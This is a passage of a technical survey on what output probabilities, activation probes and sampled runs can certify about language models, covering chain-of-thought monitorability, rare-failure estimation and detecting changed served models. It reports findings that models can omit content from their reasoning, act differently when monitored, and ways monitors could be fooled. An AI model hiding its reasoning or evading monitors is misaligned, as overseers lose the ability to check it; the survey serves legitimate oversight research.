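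Models' ability to control what they write has also changed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the lack of such control as reassuring. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in this study control fell with more reinforcement learning and rose by up to four percentage points when researchers told the models about the monitoring. Later results that year were less reassuring. Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase control. The UK institute found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Its tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this unprompted. The institute also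 found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether a monitor is present, which can bias rollouts too.

Wang, Low and colleagues call silent reasoning and control over the text imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. This would most weaken judges that read the reasoning, including those that count how many rollouts mention a test. Forced sentences would also become less useful, because a shorter chain of thought has fewer sentence boundaries to score, and a model that can leave a suspicion out of its text may give the forced sentence a low probability. Forced answering doesn't depend on written steps, and a model that can solve a problem silently may give its answer more reliably when cut short.

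Probes depend less on written reasoning, because a model must compute its answer in its activations whether or not it writes the steps. But some probes still rely on revealing text, and researchers often take the labels from the chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues, for example, could confirm that their models were lying only because the reasoning showed it. Researchers can count what a model does in sampled runs without any written reasoning.

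Monitoring a model's written reasoning may also catch fewer harmful tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) says this monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning and misses those that don't. If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics in its activations, fewer harmful tasks will require it to write down its reasoning.

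Training can also make models easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its chain of thought carries information about its own output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the response. If a model refuses half of a set of requests and its reasoning always makes clear which half, the reasoning carries one bit. The reward uses no labels or monitor, so the model has no particular detector to learn to avoid. Training with this reward made three model organisms with degraded reasoning easier to monitor. In models without degraded reasoning, it helped both chain-of-thought monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. However, the reward covers only information about the output, so a model could earn it in full while leaving out of its reasoning a suspicion or goal that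 doesn't affect that response.

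## What each signal can certify

An overseer deciding whether to release a model needs to certify claims about it, and a detector that usually works is not enough for that. To certify a claim is to support it with a stated error and stated assumptions. For example, an overseer might certify with 95% confidence that a model leaks a password in fewer than 1% of runs on a given set of prompts. Output probabilities, probes and sampled runs support different claims of this kind.

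### A lower bound from output probabilities

The probability of one forced sentence is exact, but most behaviours can take the form of many sentences. An overseer can list several of them and add up their probabilities at a given point in the text:

P(behaviour) ≥ P(s₁) + P(s₂) + … + P(s_k)

This holds if every listed sentence counts as the behaviour, whatever the model writes next, and no listed sentence is the beginning of another. A response that starts with "The user might be testing me" also starts with "The user might be testing", so adding both would count that response twice.

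*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses such sums to measure how readily a model reproduces its training data. In one example, Llama 1 13B received the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Three continuations of equal length, one identical to the original and two nearly identical, had probabilities of 0.1431, 0.1477 and 0.0671. The model therefore reproduces the passage exactly or almost exactly at least 35.8% of the time, but exactly only 14.3% of the time.

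Beam search finds the continuations by extending the most likely partial texts one token at a time and dropping the rest. This takes about as much computation as 20 sampled runs. In a test on Llama 2 7B, the resulting bound was 89% of the rate estimated from 10,000 samples. The method suits memorised text, whose probability is concentrated on a few wordings. If a model could phrase a suspicion in thousands of ways, the bound would probably be far below the true rate.

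The sum gives no upper bound, because the missing wordings could have any share of the remaining probability. For an upper bound, the overseer has to add up the responses that don't show the behaviour:

P(behaviour) ≤ 1 − (total probability of responses known not to show it)

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the rate of harmful responses to a prompt. Its program repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished response by one token, and a fixed rule classifies each finished response as harmful or harmless. If the harmful responses found so far have a total probability of 0.05 and the harmless ones 0.70, the rate of harm is between 5% and 30%. The bounds hold whenever the search stops, and a longer search narrows them. In tests on leaked private data, insecure code and toxic text, the program certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often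 as a sampling-based method did, with less computation.

Certifying that a prompt is safe is harder, because harmless responses must together account for nearly all the probability. If a model gives its top choice a probability of 0.9 at every token, its likeliest response of 100 tokens has a probability of only 0.00003. It would take at least about 19,000 such responses to account for even half the total probability.

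### An upper bound from clean runs

Sampled runs can give an upper bound without listing any responses. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the behaviour's rate is about 1%, because a model with a higher rate would produce 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time. When some runs show the behaviour, sampling bounds the rate from above and below. The 3 mentions of a test in 100 replies to the payroll message give a 95% interval from 0.6% to 8.5%.

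Developers often report zero failures without giving an upper bound on the failure rate. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. The formula gives an upper bound of about 0.11% for that result. Certifying 99.999% reliability would take about 300,000 clean runs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) consider sampling on that scale prohibitively expensive.

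The bound assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If it catches only a share t of them, the bound rises to 3/(n × t), so a judge that misses half the failures doubles it. The bound also applies only to the population the prompts were sampled from. One run on each of 300 randomly chosen user requests bounds the average failure rate across all requests, but the model could still fail every time on a request that makes up less than 1% of traffic. If the model detects that it is being tested, the bound may not hold in ordinary use.

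### Error rates for a probe

A probe's score can support a claim about the model only if the overseer has labelled cases to check it against. The overseer sets some of these cases aside as a calibration set, measures the probe's errors on them and assumes that new cases are similar. Conformal prediction is a way to turn those measurements into a guarantee.

For each of n calibration cases, the overseer computes a score that is high when the probe did badly:

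s = 1 − (probability the probe gave to the true label)

The threshold q is the k-th smallest of these scores, where α is the allowed error rate and

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new case, the overseer computes the same score for every possible label and keeps the labels whose score is at most q. With 99 calibration cases and an allowed error of 10%, k is 90. Suppose the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely. The score of its true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the overseer has at least a 90% chance of keeping the true label. This guarantee holds even for a poor probe, but the overseer will then often keep both labels and learn nothing about the case from the probe.

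The guarantee is an average over all cases. If 1% of replies are deceptive, a probe that labels every reply honest is right 99% of the time but catches none of the deceptive ones. An overseer can instead calibrate on deceptive replies alone to guarantee that the probe catches a minimum share of them, but guaranteeing 99% requires at least 99 known examples. The guarantee also fails when new cases differ in kind from the calibration set, or when further training changes the activations.

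Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used a probe to save computation. The probe read the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and predicted the answer the model would give after reasoning. When the probe was confident, the system skipped the reasoning and returned the probe's prediction. On 27 classification datasets, this saved 65% of the computation on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

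Ashok and May write that the probe predicts only when there is a provable guarantee on its error, but the rule they used does not provide one. They chose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's confident predictions on validation data were right. This rule does address how often a confident prediction is right, which standard conformal prediction does not. But because they chose the threshold and measured accuracy on the same data, accuracy on new cases can fall below 90%. When the probe predicted whether a reply would follow a required JSON format, only 84% of its confident predictions on one dataset were right.

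When the probe was tested on datasets left out of both training and calibration, the system saved 81% of the computation but lost 2.3 points of accuracy on average. This test covered only two of the five kinds of task, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they provide no evidence that the probe became more cautious on unfamiliar data.

A guarantee may also cover few cases. When used to predict whether the model would decline to answer a question, the probe was confident on 44% of cases in one dataset and about 15% in another, so the overseer would need another method for the rest.

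### From an exact reading to the deployed model

An exact output probability may still differ from the probability in deployment. When a model reasons before it acts, the probability of an action is a sum over every chain of thought c that it might write:

P(action | prompt) = Σ_c P(c | prompt) × P(action | prompt, c)

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of misusing a password after 90% of its chains of thought and a 50% chance after the other 10%. The overall probability is about 5.1%, but an overseer who reads the probability after a single chain will see 0.1% nine times out of ten. Likewise, forcing the model to answer partway through a chain shows only how it answers given that partial chain.

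The overseer can sample many complete chains, read the exact probability of the action after each, and average these probabilities. The average estimates the full sum over all possible chains, with some sampling error. When Wadhwa and colleagues test reasoning models, they compute separate bounds for each sampled chain, so none of those bounds covers the model's overall behaviour.

Sampling settings also change the distribution. Many systems use top-k sampling, which keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2, token probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.74, 0.26 and 0. The deployed system can then never produce a sentence that uses the third token at that step, even though the sentence has a positive probability in the model's raw distribution. A lower bound computed from the raw distribution could therefore be false for the deployed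 system. Cooper and colleagues compute their bounds for top-k sampling with k = 40, while Wadhwa and colleagues use the raw distribution at a temperature of 1.

Correcting for a different temperature requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, which an outside evaluator often can't get. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a request to every model endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that replied, only 23% returned logprobs, and those covered just the top 5 to 20 tokens.

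The logprobs that providers return are also noisy. Chauvin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's logprobs for the same one-letter prompt fluctuated over two weeks. Providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic, as do differences in hardware. A bound computed from a provider's logprobs therefore needs repeated readings and a margin for error.

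### Detecting that a served model has changed

A certificate applies only to the model that the overseer tested, and a provider can change the model behind an endpoint without notice. Chauvin and colleagues show that noisy logprobs are still good enough to detect such changes. Their auditor sends the letter "x", requests a single token and records the logprobs. Ten requests on one date and ten on another give two average logprobs, aᵢ and bᵢ, for each of m tokens. The test statistic is the mean difference:

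S = (1/m) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

To test whether noise could explain S, the auditor pools the 20 responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recomputes the statistic. If only 1% of the splits give a value at least as large as S, noise is an unlikely explanation.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the logprob method on 58 altered versions of each of five small models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a method that repeatedly asks 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compares the wording of longer responses. The uncertainty ranges of the two best methods overlap, so the logprob method's main advantage is its lower cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly tests would cost $0.14 with logprobs, $332 with algebra questions and $146 with longer responses. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a common form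 of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to a model.

They then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so it is unclear how many of the alarms were correct. An hourly test at the usual 5% level would give about 438 false alarms a year, so they raised an alarm only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

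A positive result shows that something in the system has changed, but the cause may be new hardware or software running the same model. A negative result doesn't prove that the model is the same, because a provider could recognise the monitoring prompt and return stored logprobs, or change a setting that affects only later tokens, such as one that shortens replies.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

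Some failures matter even at rates far below one in 100,000, where counting them in sampled runs is impractical. Wu and Hilton studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They fed random token sequences to transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. The true rates, measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method they tested could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have returned zero.

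"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches to estimating how often a model produces a rare target token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having favoured those inputs. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such an input. Its best version splits the final activation from each run into two parts, treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand runs give a million artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. Importance sampling did best, but both approaches outperformed plain sampling.

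A re-evaluation in July 2026 complicates that ranking. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had scored estimates with the formula

loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. The loss is undefined when q is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In practice an overseer wouldn't know these.

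The formula also penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate of a tenth of the true rate and 1.4 for an estimate of ten times the true rate. Parulekar and Liu replaced the formula with a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They also proposed a new estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, it could treat a one-in-a-million event as six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability.

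The best method depended on how errors were penalized. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new estimator did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation beat the new estimator because extrapolation tends to overestimate. An overseer deciding on a release may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but its estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds. These results concern single tokens in very small models, so they are weak evidence about long responses from large ones.

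### Forecasting the worst prompt

With real users, the danger often comes from a few unusual prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, tried to forecast the highest failure probability among tens of thousands of prompts from a test on at most a thousand. They used prompts that ask for instructions for making dangerous substances. For each prompt, they computed p, the probability that the model would write one particular harmful answer. This is a forced-sentence probability, so it requires no sampling. They then converted it into a score:

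ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is roughly a straight line when ψ is high:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, about one should score in the top 1/n, so the forecast for the highest score is

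ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints the last formula with the opposite sign for b, which doesn't follow from the line before it.)

On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by the same factor, where p is the highest probability among those prompts. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ for 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. Log p has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast for log p is then −2.67 for 10,000 prompts, a probability of 0.2%, and −1.78 for 100,000 prompts, or 1.7%.

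Across all settings, the forecasts for the worst prompt were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first figure, the 28% that were off by more than one order of magnitude must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

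The probability of one fixed answer also leaves out harmful answers that are worded differently. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 responses per prompt and counting those with a telltale keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. This is encouraging, but the method needs many more runs. Importance sampling would need fewer, and Angell and colleagues report that their estimates also predict average and worst-case harm on new prompts.

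All these forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. If one prompt in 50,000 contains a trick that always works, a test on 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing it, and the ten highest scores will then show no sign of it. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the forecasts are usually too high, but they can be too low when the test misses a rare type of prompt with a high failure rate. Users who adapt their prompts to the model would make such underestimates more likely.

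### Extrapolating from a less safe model

For failures that are rare on a single prompt, Reichherzer and colleagues use the change that safety training made to the model. Let p_base be a token's probability before this training and p_safe its probability afterwards. They define a family of models by

log p_α = log p_base + α(log p_base − log p_safe) + constant

The model is the safety-trained one at α = −1 and the original one at α = 0. Increasing α further moves the model in the opposite direction from the safety training, so failures become more common.

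In the main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. At α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12.1%. The token probabilities of those failures also show how quickly the failure rate changes with α. If the logarithm of the rate falls by 1.5 for each unit of α, the estimate for the safety-trained model, 5.5 units away, is 0.121 × exp(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 0.00003. Measuring a rate this low directly could take hundreds of thousands of runs.

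In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. The method assumes that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line over the whole distance, and its estimates were sometimes badly wrong. For longer programs, one estimate was an eighth of the true rate and another was five times too high.

Importance sampling on the same runs doesn't assume a straight-line trend, but it can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. In one case, none of the safety-trained model's failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures. The importance-sampling estimate was 1.3% of the true rate (95% interval 0.8% to 2.0%), while extrapolation was only 31% too high. A narrow interval from importance sampling is therefore not evidence that the estimate is right.

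Extrapolation can fail for a similar reason. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gives the example of a safe model whose most likely insult is "buffoon" and an unsafe model whose most likely insult is "numbskull". Mixing in more of the unsafe model raises the probability of "numbskull" but not of "buffoon", so a line fitted to the mixtures gives an estimate far too low for the safe model.

The altered model's failures can still give a lower bound on the safe model's failure rate. The overseer can compute the exact probability of each distinct, complete failing response under the safe model and add these probabilities up. The bound holds no matter how the overseer found the responses. None of the methods for rare failures gives an upper bound that holds without assumptions about unseen failures.

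### What a probe decodes and what drives the answer

A probe can be accurate on data like its calibration set even if the model makes little use of the information the probe detects. To test this, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer "True" or "False" deceptively and examined a probe for truthfulness. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and separately by how much a small change in each one would shift the difference between the logits for "True" and "False".

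Only 2 of the top 16 features, and 22 of the top 200, appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists from the activations changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, while removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's score.

The shared features affected the answers most, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen these features partly for their influence on the answer. When the researchers ranked the features on half the data and removed them on the other half, the difference was smaller, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Most of the features closest to the probe's direction had little influence on the answer, which is more informative. This result comes from one layer of one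 model on a very simple task, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest. At the 16-feature size, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of whether the new answer was correct. So an overseer can certify a truthfulness probe's error rate without showing that the model's answer depends on what the probe detects. Showing a causal link requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

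### Four claims and three signals

The table shows how far each signal supports four claims that an overseer might want to make about a model.

| Claim | Output probabilities | Trained probe | Sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can say this | Yes, with a lower bound on how often, if the probabilities match the deployed settings | No, a high score doesn't show that the model would say it | Yes, if it appears in at least one run |
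| It will rarely do this | Only if harmless responses account for nearly all the probability, which is feasible mainly for short answers | No, error rates on labelled cases don't bound how often the behaviour occurs | Yes, below about 3/n after n clean runs, for similar prompts and a reliable judge |
| It believes this | No, they show what the model would answer | Only as an error rate against a chosen definition of belief, on data like the calibration set | No, they show how consistently it gives an answer |
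| It is the same model as before | They can reveal a change but can't prove that there was none | Not tested for this; anyone with the weights can compare them directly | They can reveal a change but can't prove that there was none, and they cost far more than logprobs |
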